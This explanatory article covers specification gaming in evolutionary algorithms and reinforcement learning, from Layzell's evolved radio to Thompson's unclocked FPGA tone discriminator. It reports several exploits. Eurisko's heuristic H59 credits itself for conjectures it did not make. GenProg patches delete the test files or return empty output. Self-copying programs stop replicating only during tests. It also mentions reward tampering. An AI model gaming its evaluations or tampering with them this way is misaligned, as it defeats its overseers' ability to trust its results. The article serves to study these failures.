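# Unintended solutions in evolutionary and sparse-reward search: the evolved radio and related cases

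## How evolutionary search and sparse rewards work, and why they need proxy objectives

Evolutionary algorithms and reinforcement learning find solutions by trial and error, using a numerical score to judge each trial. Sometimes the trials that score best don't do what the designer wanted. In the best-known case, Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002) describes an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady repeating signal, from ten transistors. Some of the high-scoring circuits didn't oscillate stably and instead seem to have amplified radio signals from computers in the same laboratory. Transistors wired at random almost never oscillate, so Layzell had also given credit for a strong output, even if it was noise, and an amplifier could earn that credit.

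### One generation of a genetic algorithm

An evolutionary algorithm scores a population of candidates, keeps the better ones, and varies them to make the next generation. The most prominent kind is the genetic algorithm, which John Holland first described in the 1960s. It usually stores each candidate as a string of bits. Mitchell (1995), in *Genetic Algorithms*, uses the example of a robot that must get from an entrance to an exit in no more than 100 moves. Two bits encode each move (10 for forward, 00 for backward, 01 for left, 11 for right), so 200 bits encode a whole attempt. There are about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ such strings, far too many to try one by one.

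A four-move version is small enough to work through by hand. Put the robot on a square grid, with the exit two squares ahead and two squares to the right. The string of bits is the genotype, which the algorithm stores and alters. The phenotype is whatever the genotype produces when it runs, in this case a walk across the grid. (In Layzell's experiment the genotype set the positions of electronic switches, and the phenotype was a live circuit.) The fitness function is the formula that gives each candidate its score. Here it is 8 minus the number of squares, counted along the grid, between the robot's final position and the exit. Suppose a random number generator supplies four strings:

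| Candidate | Genotype | Phenotype | Distance left | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 10 01 10 | forward, forward, left, forward | 4 | 4 |
| B | 11 00 11 10 | right, backward, right, forward | 2 | 6 |
| C | 10 11 10 01 | forward, right, forward, left | 2 | 6 |
| D | 00 01 00 11 | backward, left, backward, right | 6 | 2 |

None of them reaches the exit. The program now selects parents at random, with higher scores giving a better chance of selection. If the chances are proportional to the scores, B and C each have a one-in-three chance at every draw, and D has a one-in-nine chance.

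Crossover cuts two parents at the same point and swaps their tails. If B and C are cut after the fourth bit, joining the front of C to the back of B gives 10 11 11 10 (forward, right, right, forward). That walk ends at the exit and scores the full 8. The other child, 11 00 10 01, ends back at the start and scores 4. Mutation flips each bit with a probability of perhaps one in a thousand. Flipping A's fifth bit turns its left into a right and raises its score from 4 to 6. Elitism copies the best of the old generation unchanged into the new one, so that an unlucky cut can't destroy a good solution. If B survives this way, the new population scores 6, 8, 4 and 6. D has left no descendants, and the average has risen from 4.5 to 6.

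The program then scores the new population and repeats the cycle, typically for 50 to 500 generations or more. The selection method varies, and Layzell's algorithm, for instance, used rank-based selection, in which a parent's chance of being selected depends on its rank and not on how far its score exceeds the others. In every version, the selection step receives only the scores from the task, so the loop represents a goal such as an exit or an oscillator only through those scores.

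### Reinforcement learning in the same terms

Reinforcement learning trains an agent that acts step by step. Its policy is the rule that maps each situation to an action. After each action, a reward function gives the agent a number, the reward. The return is the sum of the rewards from some moment onward, with later ones counting for less. In the notation of Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, the return from step t is

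R_t = r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + …

where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now adds about 0.35 to the return, and one that arrives fifty steps from now adds about 0.005. Training changes the policy so as to raise the expected return.

A policy in reinforcement learning corresponds to a candidate in an evolutionary algorithm, and its return to the candidate's fitness. But reinforcement learning normally gives finer feedback, with a reward at every step, while a fitness function covers an individual's entire trial, as Lehman (2019) points out in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*. Many methods use these rewards to estimate the return from each action. The agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally takes a random one in case it leads to something better. Until some reward distinguishes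 a good action from a bad one, the estimates contain no useful information about the task, and the agent finds its first success largely by luck.

### When success is rare

The most faithful score seems to be 1 for success and 0 for everything else. Researchers call this a sparse reward because only rare events earn it, and most attempts yield no information. It might be enough on the toy grid, where 6 of the 256 possible strings reach the exit. But all four candidates in the table would have scored 0, including B and C, which held the two halves of a solution, so selection would not have favored them over D.

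Longer tasks make the problem much worse. Suppose one random candidate in a billion succeeds and a run tests a million candidates. The chance that the run contains at least one success is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000, or about one in a thousand. In the other 999 runs out of a thousand, every candidate scores zero, so selection has no difference in scores to act on. A 50% chance of at least one success would require about 693 million candidates.

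Even in a simple task, random actions can be very unlikely to reach a reward. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) uses an artificial problem called Blind Cliffwalk, in which the agent has to take the right action in each of n states in a row to collect the only reward. A random sequence of actions succeeds with probability 2⁻ⁿ, which is about one in 1.07 billion for 30 states.

Andrychowicz and colleagues designed a similar problem using a row of n bits. Each action flips one bit, and the agent receives −1 at every step until the row matches a target pattern. Beyond about 40 bits, they argue, standard methods are bound to fail because they never encounter any reward but −1. In their experiment, a widely used algorithm, the Deep Q-Network (DQN), solved the task only up to 13 bits. Better exploration does not help, because 40 bits have about a trillion patterns and no agent can visit a useful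 share of them. A reward that rises as the row gets closer to the target does solve the problem, because every correct flip increases it.

There is at least one alternative to a proxy objective. *Hindsight Experience Replay* describes a technique of the same name that keeps the success-only reward and relabels each failed attempt as a successful attempt to reach whatever pattern it ended on. With this technique, DQN handled 50 bits. The task must have many possible goals, so that an attempt that fails to reach one goal can count as reaching another.

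*The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) gives clear evidence that search needs rewards for intermediate steps. The researchers studied self-copying computer programs that mutate and compete for the energy to run. Programs could earn extra energy by performing logic functions on their inputs. The hardest function, EQU, compares two 32-bit strings and marks every position where they agree; the shortest program the researchers could write for it took 19 instructions. EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations when the researchers also rewarded eight simpler functions, but in none of 50 when they rewarded only EQU.

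The search needed a graded series of rewards for simpler functions, but many different series worked. When the researchers removed the reward for one or two of these functions at a time, in 36 different combinations, 124 of 360 populations still evolved EQU.

### Proxy objectives

Designers therefore score something easier to achieve. A proxy objective is a measurable score that stands in for what the designer wants, and shaping adds reward or fitness for partial progress to guide the search. The robot's distance from the exit is a proxy for the designer's actual goal, which is for the robot to get out.

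Distance has an advantage over many proxies because only a candidate at the exit can get the top score, but it can still mislead the search along the way. If a long wall stands in front of the exit, a robot stopped against the wrong side will outscore one that is halfway around it. Layzell's credit for output strength was riskier because a circuit could earn it without oscillating.

Researchers also use proxies when an accurate measurement exists but is impractical to repeat for every candidate. Lehman gives the example of an office-cleaning robot. A proper test would have someone check how dirty a carpet is before and after each trial. It is much easier to let the robot measure how much dirt it picks up, but then knocking over a plant gives it more dirt to collect. In other cases, no one knows how to write the goal down. A credit-scoring model is trained to classify accurately, while the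 lender wants loans that are efficient, legal and fair. Lehman concludes that the training objective for this kind of prediction task is nearly always a proxy. He connects this to Goodhart's law, the maxim from economics that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

Better search would therefore not eliminate proxies. An algorithm that could find a one-in-a-billion success would not need partial credit, but someone would still have to define success and spend resources checking for it.

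### Specification gaming and where the fault lies

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define specification gaming as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". When the objective is a reward, researchers also call this reward hacking. An exploit is a solution that scores well because of a flaw in the set-up.

The definition depends on what the designer intended, and the search itself does not distinguish an exploit from an invention. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move so strange that some players thought its operator had made a mistake, but the move helped win the game and people admired it. Krakovna and colleagues place that move and the exploits on a single spectrum and acknowledge that they have no objective way to divide it. They also warn that a strong algorithm may find an intricate exploit that a weaker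 one misses. The same score can therefore give sensible results with one algorithm and fail with a stronger one.

Flaws that allow unintended solutions can be in the objective, the environment or simulator, or the evaluator. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, separates badly specified fitness functions from cases in which evolution exposed a bug in the software or hardware. Its successor for machine learning, *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), similarly distinguishes gaming the training signal from breaking the intended constraints of the environment. Neither has a separate category for the evaluator's faults in measurement and judgement, which are common enough to need one.

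An objective is faulty when its formula rewards the wrong thing even when everything else works. In a block-stacking task that Krakovna and colleagues describe, the designers wanted a red block on top of a blue one and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent instead turned the red block upside down, which raised its bottom face off the table, and the reward function measured that height correctly.

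When the environment has a fault, the candidate acts in a world that differs from the one the designer had in mind. A simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, which the simulator's physics allowed. Krakovna and colleagues think the underlying problem is a false assumption, which designers can also make about the real world. Their example is a traffic-routing system whose designers assume that the road network's software has no security holes.

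The evaluator is everything that turns a candidate into a score, whether test cases, a simulator, a measuring instrument, a judge or a proof checker. A simulator often supplies both the environment and the measurement. Errors in its physics belong to the environment, and errors in how it records or judges the result belong to the evaluator. In one experiment, human judges watched a simulated hand that was meant to grasp an object, and the agent learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping it. The goal and the physics were right, but the judges had a misleading view. An extreme case of evaluator failure is reward tampering, in which an agent alters the stored reward or the preferences of the people who supply it.

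A comment under the forum copy of *Specification gaming* argues that even a reward function that captured the task perfectly would not be enough, because its designers would also have to understand the world it runs in, and the agent would have to be unable to tamper with the machine it runs on.

To locate a fault, it helps to ask whether a new formula, a corrected environment or a better measurement would remove the exploit's high score. In some cases, more than one of these repairs would work. The amplifiers in Layzell's laboratory would probably have lost their high scores if the formula had not rewarded noise, if shielding had blocked the computers' radio signals, or if the instruments had sampled each circuit for longer than two milliseconds.

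## Simulated creatures and programs that exploited their tests, 1983 to 2015

Exploits appeared in software long before Layzell's amplifiers. The people who ran the searches usually treated them as bugs to fix before the real experiment, and few wrote them up. Most of the accounts below come from the collection by Lehman and colleagues, which recorded some of them two decades after the event. The oldest case has a better source, because the programmer described it himself in a journal article.

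### A heuristic that credited itself

Douglas Lenat of Stanford University conceived Eurisko in 1976 as a program that would learn by discovery. It produced variants, tested them and kept the better ones, though it wasn't a genetic algorithm. It worked in fields from number theory to chip design and stored each concept as a record with named slots. Its heuristics, or rules of thumb, were also records, so a heuristic could inspect and rewrite other heuristics. Each record had a Worth, a usefulness rating from 0 to 1000, and other things being equal, Eurisko gave priority to heuristics with a higher Worth.

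Lenat, in *EURISKO* (1983), recalls that H59, one of the first heuristics the program wrote for itself, soon had a Worth of 999. He and his colleagues read it with some excitement but couldn't see what made it so good. When they monitored it, they found that whenever a new conjecture received a high Worth, H59 added its own name as one of the discoverers. The conjectures may well have deserved their ratings, but H59 altered the record of who had made them, and its own rating depended on that record.

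In Lenat's paper, the heuristic assigned itself part of the credit for conjectures. In a later retelling on the AI Alignment Forum, Alex_Altair and Dixon-Luinenburg write that it named itself as the creator of other useful heuristics.

Lenat had trouble preventing this because Eurisko's heuristics had full access to its code, including any safeguard he wrote there. He eventually put a small "meta-level" of code where the heuristics could not modify it. Another troublesome heuristic, which called for eliminating every machine-made heuristic, needed no such fix because it was among the first that Eurisko eliminated.

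Lenat wanted loopholes when he used the same program, Eurisko, to design fleets for a wargame. The Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron tournament gave each player a trillion imaginary credits and more than a hundred pages of rules for spending them on warships. Eurisko mutated fleets, simulated battles between them and kept the winners. Under the rules, a hit on a ship's crew cut their number to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko therefore designed ships that needed 99 crew and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. It also included one tiny ship that ordinary weapons couldn't hit. If a battle went badly, the rules let a player leave that ship alone at the front, repair all the others behind it and in effect start again.

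Eurisko's fleet won the national tournament in 1981. The organizers then banned repairs, among other changes, and in 1982 Eurisko won again with a very different fleet that suited the new rules. Lenat conceded that little of this would apply to a real navy, but his goal was to win the tournament, so for him the loopholes were solutions. He described the tournament's directors as chagrined.

### Creatures that scored by being tall

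In 1994 Karl Sims, then at the computer maker Thinking Machines, published a system that evolved the bodies and controllers of simulated creatures together. Each body was made of connected blocks, and a small network turned signals from the body's sensors into forces at its joints. A typical run had a population of 300 creatures and lasted 50 to 100 generations, with the best fifth surviving each generation. The creatures evolved to paddle, crawl and hop, and they remain among the best-known in the field.

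Sims's first attempts at locomotion on land went less well. The fitness function was a creature's average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. He hoped the creatures would evolve limbs or move like snakes. Instead, they evolved to be tall and rigid and to fall over, and some somersaulted as they fell, which kept them moving longer.

Some arithmetic shows why falling paid so well. The sizes here are invented for illustration and are not those of Sims's creatures. Take a uniform rigid tower of mass m and height h that pivots about its foot. As it topples, its center of mass drops by h/2, which releases an energy of mgh/2, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. That energy goes into rotation, and the rotational energy of such a tower is ½ · (mh²/3) · ω², where ω is its angular speed. Setting the two equal gives ω² = 3g/h, so the top reaches the ground at a speed of

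v = ωh = √(3gh)

For a tower 5 meters tall, that is about 12 meters per second.

The top of the tower is moving straight down at the moment of impact, but the score that Sims published ignores vertical motion and counts only how far the fall carries the body sideways. The tower's center of mass ends up about 2.5 meters from where it started, an average of 0.25 meters per second over the ten-second test. A walker that shuffles along at 0.2 meters per second for the whole test covers 2 meters and scores lower. Starting from a slight lean, the tower falls in about two seconds and can lie still for the other eight.

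The tower is also much easier for a search to improve. Its score rises in proportion to its height, so a mutation that lengthens the body raises the score immediately, with no change to the controller. A walking creature scores little until several joints move in a coordinated way. If the tower tumbles on for one more body length, its center travels 7.5 meters in total, three times as far as in the fall alone, which is consistent with the somersaults.

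Sims fixed this without changing the formula by letting every creature collapse before the test began. The simulator first ran with no friction or muscle forces until the creature's center of mass stopped sinking, and then started to measure speed.

The same behavior, falling, was acceptable under a different goal. In *Evolving 3D Morphology and Behavior by Competition* (Sims, 1994), creatures competed for control of a cube. Some evolved to be exceptionally tall and fell onto the cube before their opponents could reach it.

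Peter Krcah of Charles University in Prague, who built on Sims's work with a different simulator, needed two rounds to find out what his scoring formula rewarded. He wanted creatures that jumped as high as possible, so he scored each one by the highest point its center of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 centimeters tall that jumped about 7 centimeters. Some produced a tall tower that never moved but scored well because its center of gravity started high.

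So Krcah changed the score to measure how far from the ground the block that started lowest got. A motionless tower now earned nothing for its height. In the new experiments, some individuals improved on the earlier jumps nearly tenfold, and they were extremely tall. When Krcah watched them, he saw a long thin pole with a few large blocks on top, like a head. The block he was measuring was the creature's foot. The creature kicked it off the ground and toppled head first, which swung the foot up into the air.

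Sims scored jumping by the greatest height of a creature's lowest part. If that means whichever part is lowest at each moment, a somersault earns very little, since the head is near the ground while the foot is in the air. Krcah's formula picked one block at the start and tracked only that block, so a creature could score well by somersaulting.

A formula can also leave out a requirement so obvious that nobody thinks to write it down. Christian Gagné and colleagues evolved a lens system that was twice as good as two designs that an earlier paper had identified as probably optimal. The system met every formal requirement of the problem, but one of its lenses was more than 20 meters thick.

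### Programs that passed their tests

GenProg evolves repairs to faulty software. Its user supplies a program's source code, one or more tests that the program fails, and other tests that it passes and should keep passing. GenProg builds patches from code elsewhere in the same program. A patch's fitness depends on how many tests the patched program passes. As *Patch Quality and Diversity of Invariant-Guided Search-Based Program Repair* (2020) points out, a patch can pass all the tests and still break a requirement that no test covers.

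Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program. Their tests checked whether the numbers in the program's output were in order. GenProg produced a patch that made the program return an empty list every time, which passed because an empty list has no numbers out of order. A test that compared the output's contents with the input's would have rejected the patch.

In other experiments, programs scored higher the closer their output was to the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, many perfect solutions suddenly appeared, but when the researchers read the programs, they found them plainly broken. One candidate had deleted the text files when it ran, and without them the test function gave it and its peers perfect scores, which made selection between them impossible. H59 had benefited from a similar mistake, since it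 too could write to something its own evaluation relied on.

In a third project, the researchers limited how much processor time a program could use, to stop runaway computations. GenProg produced programs that slept forever. A sleeping program uses no processor time, so these programs never reached the limit.

Patches that look like real repairs can cause more trouble than absurd ones. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined the patches that researchers had reported for GenProg and two similar systems, RSRepair and AE. The overwhelming majority were incorrect. Most didn't even produce the right output for the inputs in their own test suites, and had passed only because of errors in the software that evaluated them.

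The literature review in *Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017) reports that the vast majority of patches from the three systems avoided the bug simply by deleting functionality. If a program crashes on one kind of file, removing the code that handles such files stops the crash, and the remaining tests still pass unless one of them needs that code. A weak test suite can let such patches through whether the search is evolutionary or random. RSRepair picks patches at random from the same space that GenProg searches, and it can be just as effective.

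In *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (2025), GenProg's creators, Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, value it mainly as an existence proof that a machine could generate useful patches for real bugs. That claim holds even if most of its patches were wrong.

Test cases can also contain a pattern their designers did not intend. Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune were studying why neural networks forget old skills when they learn new ones. They evolved networks that had to learn, within a single lifetime, which objects were food and which were poison. They had already prevented one shortcut by shuffling the edible and poisonous objects in every generation, so that evolution could not build the answers into the networks.

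Networks with almost no connections scored very well, even though they ignored most of their sensory input and so couldn't have been telling food from poison. The experiment always alternated the two, so a network could make the right choice every time by reversing its last result (if the last object was good, leave this one) without examining the object. This shortcut stopped working when the researchers randomized the order.

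### Errors in the simulated world

A simulator advances in small time steps. The Euler method, the simplest way to do this, assumes that speeds and forces stay constant during each step. Sims's simulator used it at first, and it worked well for ordinary movements. In fast movements the errors accumulated, and some of his swimming creatures evolved to twitch small parts of their bodies very quickly. The errors added energy, which drove the creatures through the water at unrealistic speeds.

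A frictionless weight on a spring, which is a textbook case and far simpler than a swimming creature, shows why quick movements gain so much. At every step, the Euler method multiplies the weight's energy by

1 + ω²·Δt²

where ω is now the angular frequency of the oscillation and Δt is the length of the step. With steps of one millisecond, a weight that swings back and forth once a second gains about 4% in energy over that second. A weight that swings ten times a second ends up with about 51 times the energy it started with.

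Sims's creatures also exploited an error in the collision code that threw a creature into the air when two corners of its body touched in a certain way. He patched these faults, and the system he published used a more accurate method that estimates its error and adjusts the step length to match.

Nick Cheney and colleagues met a related problem with soft robots made of small cells, some of which swelled and shrank like muscles. A robot's score was the distance it traveled in a fixed time. To save computation, the simulator used long time steps for robots with few cells and short steps for robots with many, on the assumption that these would be unstable.

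The robots evolved to have only a few cells. During a long time step, a cell at the bottom could sink into the floor before the simulator detected the collision and pushed it back out. Suppose, for illustration, that a cell moves down at one meter per second. It can sink one millimeter in a one-millisecond step and ten millimeters in a ten-millisecond step. If the floor pushes back like a spring, the energy it returns grows with the square of the depth, so the longer step supplies a hundred times as much. The robots used this added energy to vibrate and drift quickly across the ground. Cheney's team increased the damping at the floor, raised the minimum size of a robot and changed the rule for the time step.

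Ready-made simulators had such faults too. By the early 2000s several groups had rebuilt Sims's system on ordinary PCs, and *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies* describes deficiencies in the off-the-shelf physics engines available for such work. The makers of NERO, a 2005 video game in which players train evolving robots, ran into a little-known bug in a commercial game engine. Players were supposed to put up walls so that the robots would learn to walk around them. During development, the robots instead evolved a wiggle that carried them straight up and over the walls. After the team fixed the bug, the robots went around the walls. An evolutionary algorithm later exploited a bug in the Atari game Q*bert.

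In 1997 Robert Feldt used evolution to design the control software for a brake that stops aircraft as they land on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable, and the software varies the pressure on two drums attached to the cable. A good controller had to stop the aircraft without too much stress on the airframe, the hook, the cable or the pilot. Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but it almost immediately produced controllers with nearly perfect scores, even for heavy bombers.

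Feldt could find no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he began to suspect the simulator. A computer stores a number in a fixed amount of memory, and in some formats a number that grows too large starts again from zero. A 16-bit counter, for instance, goes up to 65,535, and adding one more brings it back to 0. The controllers applied so much force that the calculation overflowed, and the simulator sometimes recorded a force of zero. Zero force means no stress, so a brake that would have torn the aircraft apart scored as a very gentle one.

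The environment that evolution exploits can include other people's programs. Also in 1997, Risto Miikkulainen's graduate class at the University of Texas at Austin ended with a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. Most students wrote conventional search programs, but one entry used an evolved neural network whose output could represent very large coordinates. Evolution favored networks that opened with a move extremely far away, and these won many games. Their opponents enlarged their internal boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match. A full grid that reaches a million squares in every direction has about four trillion squares, whereas a program that stored only the occupied squares would have needed little memory.

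William Punch's team worked with a group of physicists to find a new low-energy arrangement of carbon atoms, similar to the hollow "buckyball" molecule. The physicists had a well-tested model of the forces between the atoms, and Punch's team used the energy it calculated as the fitness function. Because of a gap in the model, the search returned structures with very low energy in which all the atoms sat at the same point in space.

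The physicists asked why the genetic algorithm had violated the laws of physics, and Punch's team asked why the physics model had allowed it. Both questions were reasonable, because a model can be accurate for every arrangement chemists meet in practice and still give meaningless results when there is no distance between atoms, a case nobody had needed it to handle before. The physicists ruled out overlapping atoms and ran the search again. It found another set of solutions with excellent energies, but these broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

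### Organisms that stopped replicating during a test

Charles Ofria, a co-author of the experiment on the EQU function, worked with the same kind of self-copying programs. To study how they evolve to withstand harmful mutations, he had to keep them from also evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, moved the mutant to a separate test environment and measured how fast it copied itself there. If the mutant was faster than its parent, the system deleted it.

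Replication rates held steady for a while and then began to rise again. Ofria eventually noticed that the test environment always gave the organisms the same inputs. Some mutants happened to stop replicating when they received those inputs, so they appeared harmless in the test, returned to the population and replicated quickly there. The organisms needed no notion of being tested, because the test deleted fast mutants that kept replicating normally during it and spared those that stopped.

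Ofria then gave the test environment the same random inputs as the ordinary one. That helped, but replication rates kept rising. Organisms could speed up their replication by performing certain tasks, and some evolved to perform them only part of the time, at random. An organism that performed such a task half of the time had a 50% chance of showing no improvement in the test, and if it survived, it could replicate faster afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by dropping the separate test. He tracked replication rates along each line of descent in the real population and removed any organism that was about to outpace its ancestors.

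### What researchers did about it

Researchers usually patched the flaw, ran the search again and looked at what evolved. GenProg's users changed the fitness function or prohibited the offending behavior, and eventually got working repairs. Sims's *Evolved Virtual Creatures* offers a video with a reel of "Virtual Creature Bloopers", outtakes in which creatures cheated in unexpected ways. *Qualities, challenges and future of genetic algorithms* (Vié, Kleinnijenhuis and Farmer, 2021) still lists the choice of objective function among the long-standing difficulties of genetic algorithms, along with others such as how to encode a solution.

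Researchers had to inspect the results themselves, because exploits earned excellent scores. Krcah's table of results showed a tenfold improvement in jumping, and only watching the creatures revealed that none of them jumped. Feldt became suspicious because success came too soon. Lenat reviewed Eurisko's output after about every 12 hours of machine time, deleting heuristics he thought invalid and rewarding ones he liked. He credited himself with about 60% of the tournament victory.

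Sometimes it took an expert to spot the problem. Marc Schoenauer used evolutionary search to infer underground rock layers from the echoes of controlled explosions, scoring candidates by a standard geological criterion. His team was delighted with the results until a specialist saw the layouts. They were chaotic heaps of many-sided rocks, and the specialist said that nobody with any experience of seismic data could take them for a solution.

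This approach suited experiments that were easy to repeat and whose failures were easy to see. It could still take several rounds, as Krcah and Ofria found, and Punch's physicists gave up after two. Feldt made use of his failure, since a search that breaks a simulator so readily can also be used to find faults deliberately. His work on using evolution to test software became an early contribution to what is now search-based software engineering.

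## Thompson's evolved tone discriminator, 1996 to 1999

In the mid-1990s, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex evolved circuits on a real chip and scored each one by measuring its behavior there, an approach known as intrinsic hardware evolution. He used no simulator, so he had none to repair if the search exploited a flaw, as a researcher could in cases like Feldt's aircraft brake. His best-known circuit distinguished two tones as he intended, but it depended on the piece of silicon and the range of temperatures in which it had evolved.

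### A chip without a clock

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip that its user can rewire by loading new data. It holds a grid of small cells that can each perform a simple logic function, such as AND, and pass signals to their neighbors. Bits in the chip's memory determine what each cell does and where its inputs come from. Thompson (1995) proposed treating these bits as a genotype and the physical circuit they set up as the phenotype.

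Digital designers want the cells to handle only 0s and 1s, but the cells are made of transistors, whose voltages pass through every value in between. Most designers therefore add a clock, a signal that ticks at a fixed rate, and let a circuit feed its output back into its input only on a tick. Every gate then has time to settle at 0 or 1 before its inputs change again, so the designer can ignore the intermediate voltages.

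Thompson took away the clock and let signals loop back at any moment. He argued that people need a clock and limits on feedback because they would otherwise have to solve equations covering every piece of metal and silicon in the circuit at once. An evolutionary algorithm only has to compare measurements. Thompson also wanted the search to be free to use physics that a programmer would leave out of a simulation, so he used the physical chip.

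### The experiment

*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes the first evolution of an FPGA's configuration on the chip itself. Thompson used a 10 by 10 corner of a Xilinx XC6216, which has 4,096 cells. Each cell took 18 bits to configure, so a genotype had 1,800 bits. No setting could damage the chip, so the algorithm could try any bit string.

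The inputs were square waves, which alternate between a low and a high voltage, at 1 kHz and 10 kHz. The output had to go to 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. A clock would have made this easy, because the circuit could have counted the ticks between voltage changes, but Thompson allowed no clock and no parts outside the chip. Many people thought the task was impossible under those conditions. A cell passes a signal on in less than 5 nanoseconds, so a signal that ran through all 100 cells in a row would come out within half a microsecond. But the 10 kHz wave stays high for about 50 microseconds at a time, and the 1 kHz wave for about 500.

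The population started as 50 random strings. In each generation, the best string survived unchanged, and the other 49 came from parents picked by rank-based selection. Crossover happened with a probability of 0.7, and each new string had 2.7 mutations on average.

To score a string, a computer loaded it onto the chip and played ten half-second tones, five of each frequency, in a new random order every time. An analog integrator, which adds up a voltage over time, gave a reading i_t for each tone t. The fitness function was

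fitness = (1/10) · | k₁ · (sum of i_t over the 1 kHz tones) − k₂ · (sum of i_t over the 10 kHz tones) |

The vertical bars mean that only the size of the difference counts, so either tone could be the high one.

When Thompson set the constants k₁ and k₂ to 1, a circuit that just copied its input to its output received a small fitness score, because the integrator responded slightly differently to the two frequencies. The search got stuck on these useless circuits. He then adjusted the constants to 1/30,730.746 and 1/30,527.973, so that a plain copy scored zero.

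Earlier attempts had failed for lack of partial credit. They checked only whether the output was above or below the voltage that separates 0 from 1, whereas the integrator also registered small shifts in the average. With it, the best circuit in the population improved as follows:

| Generation | Output for 1 kHz | Output for 10 kHz |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | steady 5 volts | steady 5 volts |
| 220 | roughly a copy of the input | roughly a copy of the input |
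| 650 | high, with occasional drops | roughly a copy of the input |
| 1,400 | mostly high, irregular | mostly low, irregular |
| 2,800 | low | high, with rapid glitches |
| 3,500 | steady low | steady high |

Progress wasn't smooth. At generation 1,100 the output for 1 kHz was almost perfect, but by generation 1,400 a messier circuit that separated the tones better had taken over. Later the high and low outputs swapped, which the formula allowed. The last rare spikes disappeared around generation 4,100, and Thompson saw no further change up to generation 5,000, where he ended the search. The 250,000 tests took five seconds each, or about 14 days in total. The whole experiment lasted two to three weeks, during which he worked on something else.

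### Cells with no path to the output

Thompson then tried to find out which cells mattered. A program picked a cell at random, fixed its output at 0 or 1 and measured the circuit again. If performance dropped, the program released the cell; otherwise it left the cell fixed and picked another. Some losses were too small for the automatic test to catch, so he checked for those by watching an oscilloscope for several minutes at a time. He could fix 68 cells at once without hurting performance, but the other 32 were necessary.

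Some of the 32 cells had no connected path to the circuit's output. Holding one of those in the top-left corner at a constant value had a small effect, such as a stray pulse or a short delay when the tone changed. Another, at the bottom right, had two working connections passing through it but sent its own result nowhere. Holding that result constant still badly degraded the circuit. Thompson suspected that these cells influenced their neighbors through the shared power supply or through electromagnetic coupling, in which a changing current in one component disturbs another nearby.

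Magazine accounts exaggerated how strange this was. Davidson (1997), in *Creatures from primordial silicon*, counts five such cells in addition to the 32 and says that the circuit stopped working without them. Thompson included these cells in the 32, and only one of them had a severe effect.

The claims about efficiency also grew. In *Evolving A Conscious Machine*, Taubes (1998) reports Thompson's estimate that a human designer would have needed 10 to 100 times as many logic elements, or else a clock. In his own paper, Thompson had claimed only a significant saving in silicon, and he admitted that a "genius" designer might prove him wrong.

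### How the circuit measured time

Layzell (1998) writes in *The ‘Evolvable Motherboard’* that test equipment can reach only a small part of the inside of an FPGA, which was one reason he built his own board for such experiments. In 1999 he and Thompson published a much fuller analysis of the tone discriminator. They found that it worked by timing individual pulses, the periods when the input is high.

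When the input goes high, it forces some gates to a fixed value regardless of their other inputs, just as an AND gate with one input at 0 must output 0. This breaks the feedback loops in two of the circuit's three parts. Both parts stop changing within about 20 nanoseconds and stay fixed until the pulse ends, whether the pulse lasts 50 microseconds or 500. The third part is a loop that holds the output steady.

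When the input falls, the first part starts to oscillate, and the first 100 nanoseconds of oscillation depend on the pulse's length. The other two parts turn that difference into a high or low output. The whole process takes about 200 nanoseconds, and the output then stays constant until the end of the next pulse.

So the circuit seemed to do nothing during a pulse, yet it responded to the pulse's length. Thompson and Layzell found this hard to believe and checked it in several ways. Power consumption fell to its resting level during the pulse. They routed internal signals to an outside pin, one at a time, and saw no activity. They also built a detector on the chip for electrical glitches too brief to see from outside, and it found none in the feedback loops.

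Some physical trace of the pulse's length must have survived, but Thompson and Layzell couldn't identify it. It didn't appear in a computer simulation or in a copy of the circuit they built from separate small chips. They ruled out heat from the circuit itself and guessed that a slow charge built up or drained away somewhere on the FPGA during the pulse. Another clue from the evolutionary record was that the first circuit to respond to frequency at all had exactly the same logic diagram as its parent, which didn't respond to it. The mutations had changed only details such as where a cell took an input that it never used.

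This circuit is understood except for the trace, although it's often said that nobody knows how it works. For instance, the cells with no path to the output lie on or next to the route between the first part and the others, where tiny delays matter. When Thompson and Layzell varied those delays in simulation, they got faults similar to those they had seen on the chip.

An unclocked circuit can in principle run normally for a long time and then suddenly change its behavior, which the five-second fitness tests could not rule out. The analysis also showed that such a failure was very unlikely in this circuit, because every pulse returned it to the same fixed state.

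### Other temperatures and other silicon

During the run, the chip's case had stayed within 5 degrees of 31.2°C. In that range the circuit worked perfectly with margin to spare, giving a steady high output for any frequency above about 4.5 kHz and a steady low one for any below about 1.6 kHz. Thompson warmed the chip to 43°C with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows on a breezy evening. Both frequency limits shifted, and at each temperature extreme the output for one of the two tones flicked to the wrong level for a small part of the time. The circuit could measure time only against the behavior of its own components, which changes with temperature.

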